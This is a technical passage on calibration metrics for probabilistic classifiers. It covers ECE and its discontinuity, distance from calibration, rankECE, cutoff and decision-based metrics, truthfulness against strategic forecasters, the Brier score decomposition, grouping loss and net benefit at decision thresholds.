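Experiments can only compare existing metrics on trained models. Theorists instead list requirements for a calibration metric and try to prove whether one metric can meet them all. Most of this work concerns two-outcome problems, and five requirements come up repeatedly. In the table, $f$ is the model, $f(x)$ its prediction for case $x$, $Y$ the outcome and $\mu$ the metric.

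| Requirement | In plain words | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero only under calibration | Calibrated models score zero and no others do | $\mu(f)=0$ if and only if $P(Y=1\mid f(x)=p)=p$ for every $p$ |
| Estimable from finite data | With enough cases, the sample value is close to the population value, whatever the data are like | $\mathbb{E}\lvert\hat\mu_n-\mu\rvert\to 0$ as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution |
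| Continuous | A tiny change in the predictions changes the metric only slightly | $\mu(g)\to\mu(f)$ as $\mathbb{E}\lvert g(x)-f(x)\rvert\to 0$ |
| Useful to decision-makers | If the metric is small, people who act on the predictions lose little | For every decision with losses between 0 and 1, the loss from acting on $f$ exceeds that of the best rule based on $f$ by at most a constant times $\mu(f)$ |
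| Truthful | A forecaster who knows the true probabilities does best on average by reporting them | $\mathbb{E}[\mu(p^*,Y)]\le\mathbb{E}[\mu(r,Y)]$ for true probabilities $p^*$ and any other reports $r$ |

True ECE is zero only under calibration and is useful to decision-makers, but it fails the other three requirements. The Brier score is continuous, truthful and easy to estimate, but not zero for calibrated models. Binned ECE can be zero for a badly calibrated model.

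### A tiny change that moves ECE by almost half

The standard example of discontinuity comes from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022). Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event always happens and one in which it never does. A model that predicts 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, so its true ECE is 0.

If the predictions move by 0.01, to 0.51 for the cases where the event happens and 0.49 for the others, then every prediction of 0.51 comes true and no prediction of 0.49 does. Both gaps are 0.49, and so is the ECE. With a shift of $\varepsilon$ the ECE is $0.5-\varepsilon$, so the jump gets larger as the shift gets smaller.

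Binning does not help, because the result depends on whether the number of bins is even or odd. An even number of equal-width bins puts an edge at 0.5, which separates the two predictions. With an odd number, both fall in the middle bin and their errors cancel. ECE is therefore 0.49 with 10 bins, 0 with 15 and 0.49 with 20.

The jump in ECE correctly reflects how poorly the shifted model's 0.51 describes an event that always happens, even though the model has learned to separate the two kinds of case. But the predictions are within 0.01 of a perfectly calibrated model's, and rounding them to one decimal place would restore calibration. Błasiok and colleagues think this closeness matters more, because a neural network typically gives every input a slightly different prediction, and true ECE may then greatly overstate how far the network is from calibration.

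### Distance from calibration

Their alternative measures how far the predictions would have to move:

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert$$

Strictly, the distance from calibration is an infimum. In the example it is at most 0.01, because always predicting 0.5 is calibrated and is within that distance of the example's predictions. The distance is never larger than true ECE.

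Calibration distance is also hard to calculate. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, although there are efficient approximations. The number of cases needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs or sentences.

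This distance is hard to measure because it depends on the inputs, whereas ordinary calibration metrics use only predictions and outcomes. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to two groups of cases. A calibrated model might give the groups different predictions, but a list of predictions and outcomes does not show which cases belong to which group. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest values of dCE that are compatible with the same predictions and outcomes. They construct two situations that produce identical lists, so any metric calculated from the list has the same value in both, even though the true distance is about $\alpha$ in one and about $\alpha^2$ in the other.

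Three metrics come as close as this limit allows, up to constants or a further power. They call a metric "consistent" if powers of dCE bound it from above and below. The first is smooth calibration error:

$$\text{smCE}(f)=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(f(x))\,(Y-f(x))\bigr]$$

The maximum runs over weights $w$ between −1 and 1 that change by no more than the prediction does. In the two-group example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so the errors nearly cancel and smCE stays small. If the weights could change freely, the formula would give true ECE.

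Interval calibration error adds the width of the widest bin to binned ECE and takes the smallest total over all binnings. A kernel metric compares every pair of cases, multiplying their errors and giving more weight to pairs with similar predictions. The kernel metric is consistent if the weights follow a sharply peaked Laplace curve, but not if they follow the more common bell curve.

The relationships between these quantities, with $\underline{d}$ for the lower distance, are

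$$\tfrac12\,\underline{d}\le\text{smCE}\le 2\,\underline{d},\qquad \underline{d}\le\text{dCE}\le\text{intCE}\le 4\sqrt{\underline{d}}.$$

These bounds can be very loose. If the lower distance is 0.0004, they allow the true distance to be anything up to 0.08.

Anyone who must use bins can get an upper limit on the distance from calibration by adding the bin width to the ECE, as Błasiok and colleagues recommend. Fifteen equal-width bins are each 0.067 wide. Guo and colleagues' temperature-scaled network has an ECE of 0.013, so its limit is 0.08 before allowing for sampling error. This limit is valid but too loose to separate the models in most published comparisons.

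### Why no estimator of true ECE always works

The sampling bias of binned error shrinks as bins fill up, which might suggest that a better estimator could recover true ECE from a large enough dataset. For models with continuous predictions, this is impossible without further assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the result for the squared true ECE,

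$$\text{ECE}_2=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(Y=1\mid p)-p)^2\bigr].$$

If the model's predictions can take every value in some interval around $c$, then any estimator $\hat E_n$ calculated from $n$ cases has a worst-case bias of at least

$$\sup_{D}\ \bigl\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_D[\hat E_n]-\text{ECE}_2(D)\,\bigr\rvert\ \ge\ \frac{c(1-c)}{2},$$

where $D$ ranges over all possible distributions of the data. The bound does not contain $n$. At $c=0.5$ it is 0.125, which is the squared error of a model that is off by 35 points on every prediction.

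Two imaginary worlds show where the bound comes from. In both, a model's predictions lie close to 0.5 and never repeat. In world A, a fair coin toss decides each outcome, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated and its squared calibration error is close to 0. In world B, a coin was tossed in advance for each possible prediction to fix its outcome, so that, for example, events given a prediction of 0.5013 always happen and events given 0.5014 never do. Each prediction is off by about 0.5, which gives a squared calibration error of about 0.25.

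A sample looks the same in both worlds because the outcomes are an unpredictable string of zeros and ones and no prediction occurs twice. An estimator therefore has the same average in both worlds and must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Collecting more cases does not help because each has a new prediction.

The theorem does not apply to models that use only a few values, such as Hallenbeck's nine stated chances of rain. World B is also not plausible for a trained network. The theorem rules out an estimator that works without assumptions, but not one that assumes the error changes reasonably smoothly with the prediction.

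Recalibration has a matching limit. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that if a method uses $n$ cases to guarantee low true ECE for every distribution, nearly all of its outputs must usually fall on at most $n^2$ distinct values. Histogram binning easily satisfies this condition. Temperature scaling produces a continuous range of values, so it cannot have this guarantee, however well it works in practice.

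### Comparing neighbours instead of bins

Chatterjee and Barber propose a metric that needs no bins and relies on a weak smoothness assumption. To calculate rankECE, sort the cases by prediction, multiply each case's error by that of the next case, add up the products and divide by the number of cases:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(y_{(i)}-p_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(y_{(i+1)}-p_{(i+1)}\bigr)$$

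Suppose a model predicts about 0.8 and is right 60% of the time. The error (outcome minus prediction) is +0.2 in 60% of cases and −0.8 in the rest, an average of −0.2. For two independent cases, the average product of the errors is (−0.2)², or 0.04, which is the squared calibration gap. Averaging the squared errors would instead give 0.28, because a squared error also includes the chance variation in a single outcome. Multiplying errors from two different cases removes that variation from the average. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly equal predictions, so they serve as two draws from the same probability.

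The expected value of rankECE is never negative and never exceeds the squared true ECE. With at least four cases, it is zero only for a calibrated model. (An individual estimate can fall on either side, as with any sample.) How far it can fall short depends on how much the gap $r(p)=P(Y=1\mid p)-p$ moves up and down across the range of predictions:

$$\bigl\lvert\text{rankECE}-\text{ECE}_2\bigr\rvert\le\frac{\text{TV}(r)+1}{n}$$

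The total variation (TV) is the sum of all the gap's rises and falls. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.1 and falls back five times, TV is 1. With 1,000 cases, rankECE is then within 0.002 of its target. In world B, the gap jumps between about +0.5 and −0.5 at every prediction, so TV is infinite and the bound is useless, as the impossibility theorem requires.

Between these extremes, rankECE can detect patterns of error that binning misses. Chatterjee and Barber construct a model whose error alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, with 25 complete cycles over its range of predictions. The squared true ECE is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, their bounds place rankECE between 0.038 and 0.04, whereas the squared binned error with ten bins is at most 0.016, wherever the bin edges are.

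They also tested four pretrained language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. From 50,000 Amazon reviews, they repeatedly drew samples of 100 to 10,000 and compared the average rankECE and the average squared binned error with a reference value. RankECE was closer to the reference for all four models, and the results on Yelp reviews were similar. The binned results depended on the number of bins:

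- With 20 reviews per bin on average, binned error stayed too high at every sample size.
- Ten bins worked well for a model trained on tweets and one that predicts star ratings, but not for the two models trained on a sentiment dataset called SST-2.
- When the number of bins was the square root of the sample size, the estimates approached the reference gradually.

This is good evidence against uncorrected binned error in small samples, but weaker evidence against binning in general. The reference value was a debiased binned error calculated on all 50,000 reviews, so the experiment measured agreement with a binned metric. Chatterjee and Barber did not include the debiased version in the small-sample comparison, although it was the obvious alternative. They also compared averages over 100 samples, which shows bias but not how far a single estimate tends to be from the reference value.

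That second kind of error can be large. For 10,000 calibrated predictions near 0.5, the paper's formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of 0.0025. If every prediction were three percentage points too high, the true rankECE would be only 0.0009, too small to distinguish from noise, while the mean bias would be six standard errors from zero. RankECE is sensitive to rapid changes in the error, but simpler metrics are better at finding a small error that always has the same sign.

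### Metrics for people who act on predictions

Rossellini and colleagues call a metric testable if it can be estimated for every distribution, and actionable if a small value protects decision-makers. They consider a user who acts whenever the prediction reaches a threshold $\tau$, with a loss of $\tau$ for a false alarm and $1-\tau$ for a missed event. True ECE, unlike distance from calibration, is actionable because it limits how much this user could reduce their loss by switching to any other rule based on the same predictions.

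In their example, the event happens in 75% of cases. A model predicts 0.74 when it happens and 0.76 when it doesn't, and the user's threshold for acting is 0.75. These predictions are within 0.01 of those from a calibrated model that always predicts 0.75. But the user acts only when the event doesn't happen, for an average loss of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. Ignoring the predictions and always acting would halve the loss, and acting only when the prediction is 0.74 would eliminate it.

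A continuous metric cannot rule this out, because a small shift in predictions can change many decisions at once. The two requirements are both reasonable, but they conflict, so a better formula won't satisfy both.

Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise called cutoff calibration error:

$$\text{Cutoff}(f)=\max_{\text{intervals } I}\ \bigl\lvert\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(x))\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)\in I\}\bigr]\bigr\rvert$$

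The sample version of this is the Kuiper statistic, the largest net error over any unbroken range of predictions. It is about 0.195 in the example with the wrong-way predictions, which is large enough to clearly warn the user.

A user could save at most twice the cutoff error by switching to another rule, provided the rule is monotone, meaning it does not switch back and forth as the prediction rises. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. Unlike true ECE, cutoff error can be estimated without assumptions about the distribution. Their explicit guarantee is very loose, though. With 10,000 cases, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within 0.22 of the true value. It establishes that the estimation error shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$, but the large-sample theory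 of the Kuiper statistic is far more useful for a significance test.

In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that restricting the rules is arbitrary and leaves some miscalibration unmeasured. One of their examples, systematic overconfidence, is a poor one because temperature scaling, which is monotone, corrects it. The objection does apply to errors that alternate in sign as the prediction rises, because these errors largely cancel over any interval.

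They also prove that no metric can both protect every user who takes predictions at face value, whatever decision the user faces, and tend to zero on samples from a calibrated model. The reason is similar to the one for the two imaginary worlds. When all the predictions in a sample differ, a rule chosen in hindsight can match every prediction to its outcome, so even calibrated predictions seem to leave much room for improvement.

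Their solution is to have users round the predictions first. Many cases then share each value, so a rule chosen in hindsight can gain less. Their metric, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), rounds each prediction at random to one of the two nearest multiples of $1/m$, so that the average stays the same, and then calculates a bound on users' losses. It chooses $m$ from the powers of two to balance this bound against the coarseness of the rounding. If SCDL is 0.02, for example, users should round to multiples of 1/64, and no rule could then improve their average result by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

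The estimation error of SCDL shrinks roughly as $\log n/\sqrt n$ for calibrated models, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for a binned ECE that offers the same protection. At a million cases these expressions equal 0.014 and 0.010, so SCDL's theoretical advantage may appear only in very large datasets, depending on constants the rates omit. In experiments, though, SCDL varied least between samples in most settings. It also kept tracking users' losses when the best correction was not monotone, while cutoff error did not.

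The table compares the main candidates on four of the five requirements.

| Metric | Zero only under calibration | Continuous | Estimable for every distribution | Protects decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ECE | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ECE with fixed bins | No | No | Yes | If they treat each bin as one prediction |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cutoff error | Yes | No | Yes | Against monotone rules |
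| rankECE | Yes | No | Yes | Against rules with few reversals |
| SCDL | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they round first |

### Truthfulness when all predictions come first

A metric's truthfulness depends on when the forecaster learns the outcomes. In the batch setting, the forecaster makes every prediction before seeing any outcome, and the outcomes are independent. Testing a trained classifier on a fixed set of images usually fits.

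A dishonest forecaster can get a better ECE than an honest one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster never repeats a prediction, so ECE without bins compares each prediction with a single outcome and is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has an ECE close to zero.

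Binning reduces the difference but does not remove it. With 10,000 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the honest predictions occupy five bins and have an average ECE of about 0.009 from chance alone, while the constant prediction occupies one bin and averages 0.004. Hartline and colleagues show that the problem is general. For every established calibration metric they consider, replacing a set of predictions with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes are.

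Their own metric, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), is perfectly truthful in the batch setting. It splits the predictions at a threshold $q$, squares the total error on each side, and averages over all thresholds between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ATB}=\int_0^1\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{r_i<q}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{r_i\ge q}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right]dq$$

To see why honesty pays, take any bin $B$ and let $p_i$ be the true probabilities. Because the outcomes are independent, their variances add up:

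$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{i\in B}p_i(1-p_i)$$

The first term is zero for an honest forecaster. Summed over all the bins, the second term is the same no matter how the cases are divided, so moving predictions between bins can't reduce it. The usual squared binned error, however, divides each bin's total by its number of cases. Every occupied bin then adds about the same amount of noise, so a forecaster can lower the error by putting predictions into fewer bins.

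The same argument shows that the familiar squared binned error is perfectly truthful with equal-mass bins, as long as ties are broken at random and the square root is not taken. Equal-mass bins fix the number of cases per bin, so the forecaster cannot manipulate it. ATB has two further advantages, in that it is continuous and, in large samples, zero only under calibration. A version of ATB with absolute values instead of squares stays within a factor of three of the lower distance from calibration, even though it uses only two bins at a time.

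### Truthfulness when outcomes arrive one by one

A weather service sees whether it rained today before it issues tomorrow's forecast. In this sequential setting, a forecaster can use later predictions to offset earlier bad luck. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three equal blocks of outcomes: fair coin tosses, then events that certainly won't happen, then events that certainly will.

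Suppose each block has 100 events and 54 of the coin tosses come up heads. An honest forecaster predicts 0.5, then 0, then 1, and has an ECE of 0.04/3, or about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also predicts 0.5 for eight of the events certain not to happen. Exactly 54 of the 108 events given a prediction of 0.5 then happen, so the ECE is zero.

No metric can completely remove the incentive to misreport. Gokul and colleagues prove that, in the sequential setting, no metric that distinguishes calibrated from miscalibrated predictions in large samples is exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent. Their example is 20 fair coin tosses followed by 20 certain events. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for each toss and 1 for each certain event, so if all the tosses come up tails, the record looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who says 0.5 throughout finishes with 20 hits out of 40, and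 a metric that favours calibrated records will give this second forecaster a better score.

That run of tails has a probability of about one in a million, and the gain that the theorem guarantees from lying shrinks exponentially as the number of predictions grows. Gokul and colleagues also construct a nearly truthful metric by taking smooth calibration error, subtracting an allowance for sampling error, and adding a small multiple of the squared error, which rewards honest reports. Lying can reduce a forecaster's expected score on this metric only by a proportion that shrinks almost exponentially with the number of predictions, so the impossibility of exact truthfulness matters little in practice.

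In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) find a more serious conflict. They also require the metric to limit the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts. Any such metric that also gives calibrated forecasts a small error must be discontinuous, and in some sequences it creates a large incentive to lie. Over $T$ rounds of such a sequence, a strategic forecaster's total error grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, while an honest forecaster's grows in proportion to $T$, so the honest forecaster's average error never disappears.

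These sequences rely on true probabilities placed exactly where the metric jumps. Qiao and Zhao therefore also study a smoothed setting, in which random noise shifts each true probability before the forecaster sees it. They take step calibration error, the KS calibration error before division by the number of cases, and average it over random subsets of the rounds. In the smoothed setting, this averaged metric protects decision-makers. It is also truthful up to a modest factor plus a small additive term, and the factor grows very slowly as the noise shrinks.

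Neither sequential result contradicts the perfect truthfulness of ATB, which holds in the batch setting, where a forecaster cannot react to outcomes. The batch result applies to most benchmarks of trained models, but forecasting tournaments and weather services have to consider the sequential results.

### Which conflicts a panel can ease

Since some of these requirements conflict, it is tempting to conclude that researchers should report several metrics. Whether that helps depends on the conflict.

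Reporting several metrics can't help with the estimation problem. The two imaginary worlds produce the same data, so no metric calculated from those data can distinguish them, whether a report includes one metric or 82. Only an assumption about how smoothly the error varies can help.

Whether a panel of metrics is truthful depends on which metrics it includes. ECE, KS and smooth calibration error all tend to give a better score to a forecaster who always says 0.5 than to an honest one, so their agreement would make the wrong conclusion look more secure. Adding the Brier score would expose the problem. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, its expected value is 0.241 for the honest forecaster and 0.250 for the constant one.

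A well-chosen pair of metrics is most useful where continuity conflicts with protection for decision-makers. For the model that predicts 0.74 and 0.76 the wrong way round, smooth calibration error is at most 0.02 and cutoff error is about 0.195. The first number shows that the predictions are close to calibrated ones, and the second shows that small differences between them are misleading, so a user with both could respond by rounding. ECE at several bin counts is no substitute for such a pair, because it cannot show whether the model is close to calibration or whether acting on its predictions is safe.

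The theorems rule out a metric that meets every requirement in every setting, but they don't rule out a good single metric for a particular purpose. A hospital willing to round its risk scores could use SCDL and give up very little. A benchmark organiser worried about gaming could use ATB. The theorems' conclusion is much weaker than the claim that any collection of metrics beats a carefully chosen one.

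## What a perfect calibration score leaves out

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without using any information about individual cases. In the constructed example with models A, B and C, 420 of 1,000 cases are positive. Suppose a fourth forecaster predicts the base rate, 0.42, for every case. The event happens in 42% of them, so the ECE and every other calibration error are 0, even though the forecasts do not distinguish any case from any other.

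The Brier score exposes the problem. The base-rate forecaster is off by 0.58 on the positive cases and by 0.42 on the rest:

$$0.42 \times 0.58^2 + 0.58 \times 0.42^2 = 0.2436$$

Model A has an ECE of 0.05, but it predicts higher probabilities for the half of cases where the event is more common. Its Brier score of 0.2172 is better.

### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from. Take all the cases that share a prediction $p_b$, and let $\bar y_b$ be the observed frequency among them. Their average squared error is the squared calibration gap, $(p_b-\bar y_b)^2$, plus the variance of the outcomes within the group, $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)$. The variance of all the outcomes together, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around the overall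 frequency $\bar y$. Averaging over the groups and substituting gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different frequencies, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and here it is 0.2436. Model A's predictions are all five percentage points too high, so its calibration part is 0.05², or 0.0025. Its two groups have frequencies of 0.25 and 0.59, each 0.17 from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.17², or 0.0289. Model A's score is therefore 0.0025 − 0.0289 + 0.2436, or 0.2172.

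| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2436 | 0.2436 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0289 | 0.2436 | 0.2172 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.0090 | 0.0036 | 0.2436 | 0.2490 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0144 | 0.2436 | 0.2356 |

Model B has the lowest ECE of the three models, but its Brier score is worse than the base-rate forecaster's. It separates the cases so weakly that its overconfidence on 100 of them worsens the score more than the separation improves it.

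Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) show in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* that the same split exists for every proper scoring rule. For log loss, the calibration part is the extra loss from using the stated probability instead of the observed frequency.

### Proper scores as a replacement for ECE

Because a useless forecaster can have an ECE of 0, it seems natural to compare models by a proper score instead. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue for this in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* and would use calibration metrics only to find faults during development. Papers often report accuracy alongside ECE, but if one model has the lower ECE and the other has the lower error rate, the two numbers do not determine which model is better.

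A proper score measures the losses of people who act on the predictions. A user with threshold $\tau$ loses $\tau$ for a false alarm and $1-\tau$ for a missed event. The Brier score is twice the user's average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For example, if the prediction is $p$ and the event does not happen, every threshold up to $p$ produces a false alarm, so the score is $2\int_0^p \tau\,d\tau = p^2$. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so Ferrer and Ramos prefer it when extreme probabilities matter.

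Selecting by ECE can lead to the wrong choice when forecasts can be combined. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that an average of calibrated models is generally not calibrated. For example, an event might have a base rate of 50% and two calibrated forecasters who each say 80% or 20%, with errors that are independent given the outcome. When both say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, so their average of 80% is too cautious. Averaging improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.131 but raises the ECE from 0 to 0.096, so someone selecting by ECE would keep one forecaster and discard the other's information.

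Ferrer and Ramos find a similar case among real image classifiers on CIFAR-10. By ECE, a recalibrated ResNet-20 was better calibrated than an unmodified RepVGG network, at 0.8% against 3.2%. But RepVGG made fewer mistakes, about 4.8% against 7.5%, and had a lower log loss, 9.2% of a base-rate forecaster's compared with 10.1% for ResNet-20. Recalibrating RepVGG lowered that figure further, to 7.4%, so a developer who can recalibrate doesn't have to choose between accuracy and calibration here.

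For diagnosis, Ferrer and Ramos propose calibration loss, the amount by which a proper score improves after recalibration, preferably fitted on other data. It measures an improvement the developer can actually achieve. One speech system had an ECE of 8.6%, which looks moderate, but its log loss was almost twice that of a base-rate forecaster, and recalibration removed 99.6% of the system's log loss.

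Calibration loss can also miss a fault that the chosen recalibration method cannot repair. On CIFAR-100, recalibrating RepVGG improved its log loss by only 0.8%. Its ECE was 5.6% before and 5.0% afterwards, both far more than chance would produce on 10,000 test images, so it seems more likely that the method was too simple for this model than that the model was already very well calibrated. Ferrer and Ramos offer the first explanation only as an alternative to the second.

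### What a proper score hides

A single proper score mixes calibration with resolution. A calibrated model that gave half the cases 0.26 and the other half 0.58 would have a Brier score of 0.2180, almost the same as model A's 0.2172. Yet model A needs recalibration, while the other model needs better information. Ferrer and Ramos accept using calibration metrics to diagnose such problems, but claim that reporting calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. That claim is too strong, because a doctor who cannot change model A can still benefit from knowing that its 64% prediction means a 59% chance.

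There is also more than one proper score. In a simulation by Ferrer and Ramos, an underconfident model, an overconfident one and a calibrated model on a harder task all had the same log loss, but their Brier scores differed.

The score is hard to interpret because it depends on the base rate. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, always predicting 1% gives a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks far better than A's 0.2172. Dividing by the base-rate forecaster's score helps. A then gets 0.89 and B gets 1.02, where a ratio above 1 means the model does worse than always predicting the base rate. But this ratio also changes with the mix of cases. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a small example in which doubling the positive cases lowers the Brier score from 0.263 to 0.217, although the model's predictions for each kind of case stay the same. The ratio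 falls from 1.05 to 0.98, so the model goes from worse than the base-rate forecaster to better.

Calibration remains difficult to measure with the decomposition. If no prediction occurs twice, the calibration part equals the whole Brier score, so analysts still need bins or a fitted curve. Chance also raises the estimates of the calibration part and resolution by nearly the same amount, so the total can be accurate even when those two estimates are not.

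Prati and Johari estimated the split for five classifiers on a dataset of yeast genes with 14 labels, once with ten bins and once with isotonic regression. The isotonic estimates of the calibration part were 0.002 to 0.003 higher, a large difference given that the binned estimates were only 0.0024 to 0.0056. Two tree-based models with nearly equal values switched order in the ranking. Recalibrating a neural network reduced its calibration part with both methods.

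The benchmark *TypedBench* (2026) reports the Brier score and its decomposition alongside ECE, and compares each ECE with what chance would produce. It simulates outcomes 200 times as if the model's stated confidences were correct, then divides the model's actual ECE by the average simulated ECE. A perfectly calibrated model would average 1 on this ratio, though chance would sometimes raise it to about 1.5.

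### Calibrated on average, wrong for each group

A perfectly calibrated model can give the same prediction to people with very different risks. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that predicts a 60% risk of cancer for a set of people. Sixty percent of them do have cancer, but the set could consist of two equally large groups, one in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The model would then understate the risk by 40 points for the first group and overstate it by 40 points for the second, but its calibration error would still be zero because the two errors cancel out in the average.

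Grouping loss measures this variation. Let $S$ be the prediction, $C$ the frequency of the event among all cases with that prediction, and $Q$ the true probability given everything in the model's inputs. For the Brier score,

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

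In the cancer example, the calibration part is 0, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible part is 0.08. The calibration part is the same as in Murphy's decomposition, and the other two add up to uncertainty minus resolution. For model A that sum is 0.2147, but predictions and outcomes alone are not enough to work out how much of it is grouping loss. This is why, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, a Brier score of 0.15 may be the best possible or quite poor.

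Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the three-part formula for any proper score and use it to show what recalibration can achieve. Recalibration applies a rule such as "replace 60% with 55%". People who shared a prediction before still share one afterwards, so the rule can reduce the calibration part but not the variation within the group, which is the grouping loss. To reduce grouping loss, a developer has to change the model so that it uses more of the information in its inputs. The irreducible part also depends on what data is available, because an additional blood test might distinguish patients who look identical in the existing data.

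Grouping loss is hard to measure because $Q$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it. Within each bin of predictions, they use half the data to find regions of the input space where outcomes differ, then use the other half to measure how often the outcome occurs in each region. They correct the result for chance and for the variation that binning creates.

Researchers estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects, even after recalibration. One recalibrated network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by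 topic had more grouping loss on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. The findings of substantial loss are stronger evidence than the findings of little or none, because a lower bound near zero may only mean that the method failed to find the regions where the model was overconfident or underconfident.

When the relevant groups are known, such as men and women or the patients of each hospital, a simpler check is to measure calibration separately for each group. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated on many overlapping groups at once. Each group has fewer cases than the whole dataset, so chance has a larger effect on its measured calibration error.

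### Errors near the decision threshold

A calibration error may not affect anyone's decisions, even if we measure it correctly and for the right group. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports ECE and the Brier score for tumour classifiers but notes that neither measures clinical utility. Utility depends on what doctors do with the predictions.

Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk reaches a threshold $\tau$. Miscalibration leads to a worse decision only if the prediction and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of $\tau$. Model A predicts 0.30 where the frequency is 0.25, and 0.64 where it is 0.59. Its errors therefore worsen decisions only when $\tau$ is between 0.25 and 0.30 or between 0.59 and 0.64.

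Net benefit measures the consequences at a given threshold:

$$\text{NB}(\tau) = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The threshold determines how much a false positive counts. A doctor who starts treating at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment subtracts a quarter as much from the net benefit as a necessary one adds. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

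| Threshold | Base-rate forecaster | Model A | Model A after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.013 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.50, A's miscalibration does no harm, and A is much more useful than the perfectly calibrated base-rate forecaster. At 0.28, doctors who use A treat everyone, while recalibration would correctly spare the 500 patients whose risk is 25%. At 0.60, they treat 500 patients whose risk is 59%, which is slightly worse than treating nobody.

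The calibration part of the Brier score averages this avoidable harm over all thresholds. For model A, twice the area under the avoidable loss is exactly 0.0025. The average is useful when nobody knows how people will use the model, but doctors with a threshold of 0.28 can't learn from it that they are in one of the two bad ranges. They can learn this from net benefit, although using it requires agreement on a threshold or a plausible range of thresholds.

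A change in calibration can therefore matter to some users and not to others. When Ferrer and Ramos made a simulated model overconfident, its error rate stayed the same, but decisions based on it became worse for users who could decline to decide and for users who considered one kind of mistake ten times as bad as another.

### How often calibration and discrimination disagree

Discrimination is the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Prati and Johari raised a classifier's probabilities to powers from 0.2 to 5. The powers at either end of that range badly distort the probabilities, but the classifier's ROC-AUC did not change.

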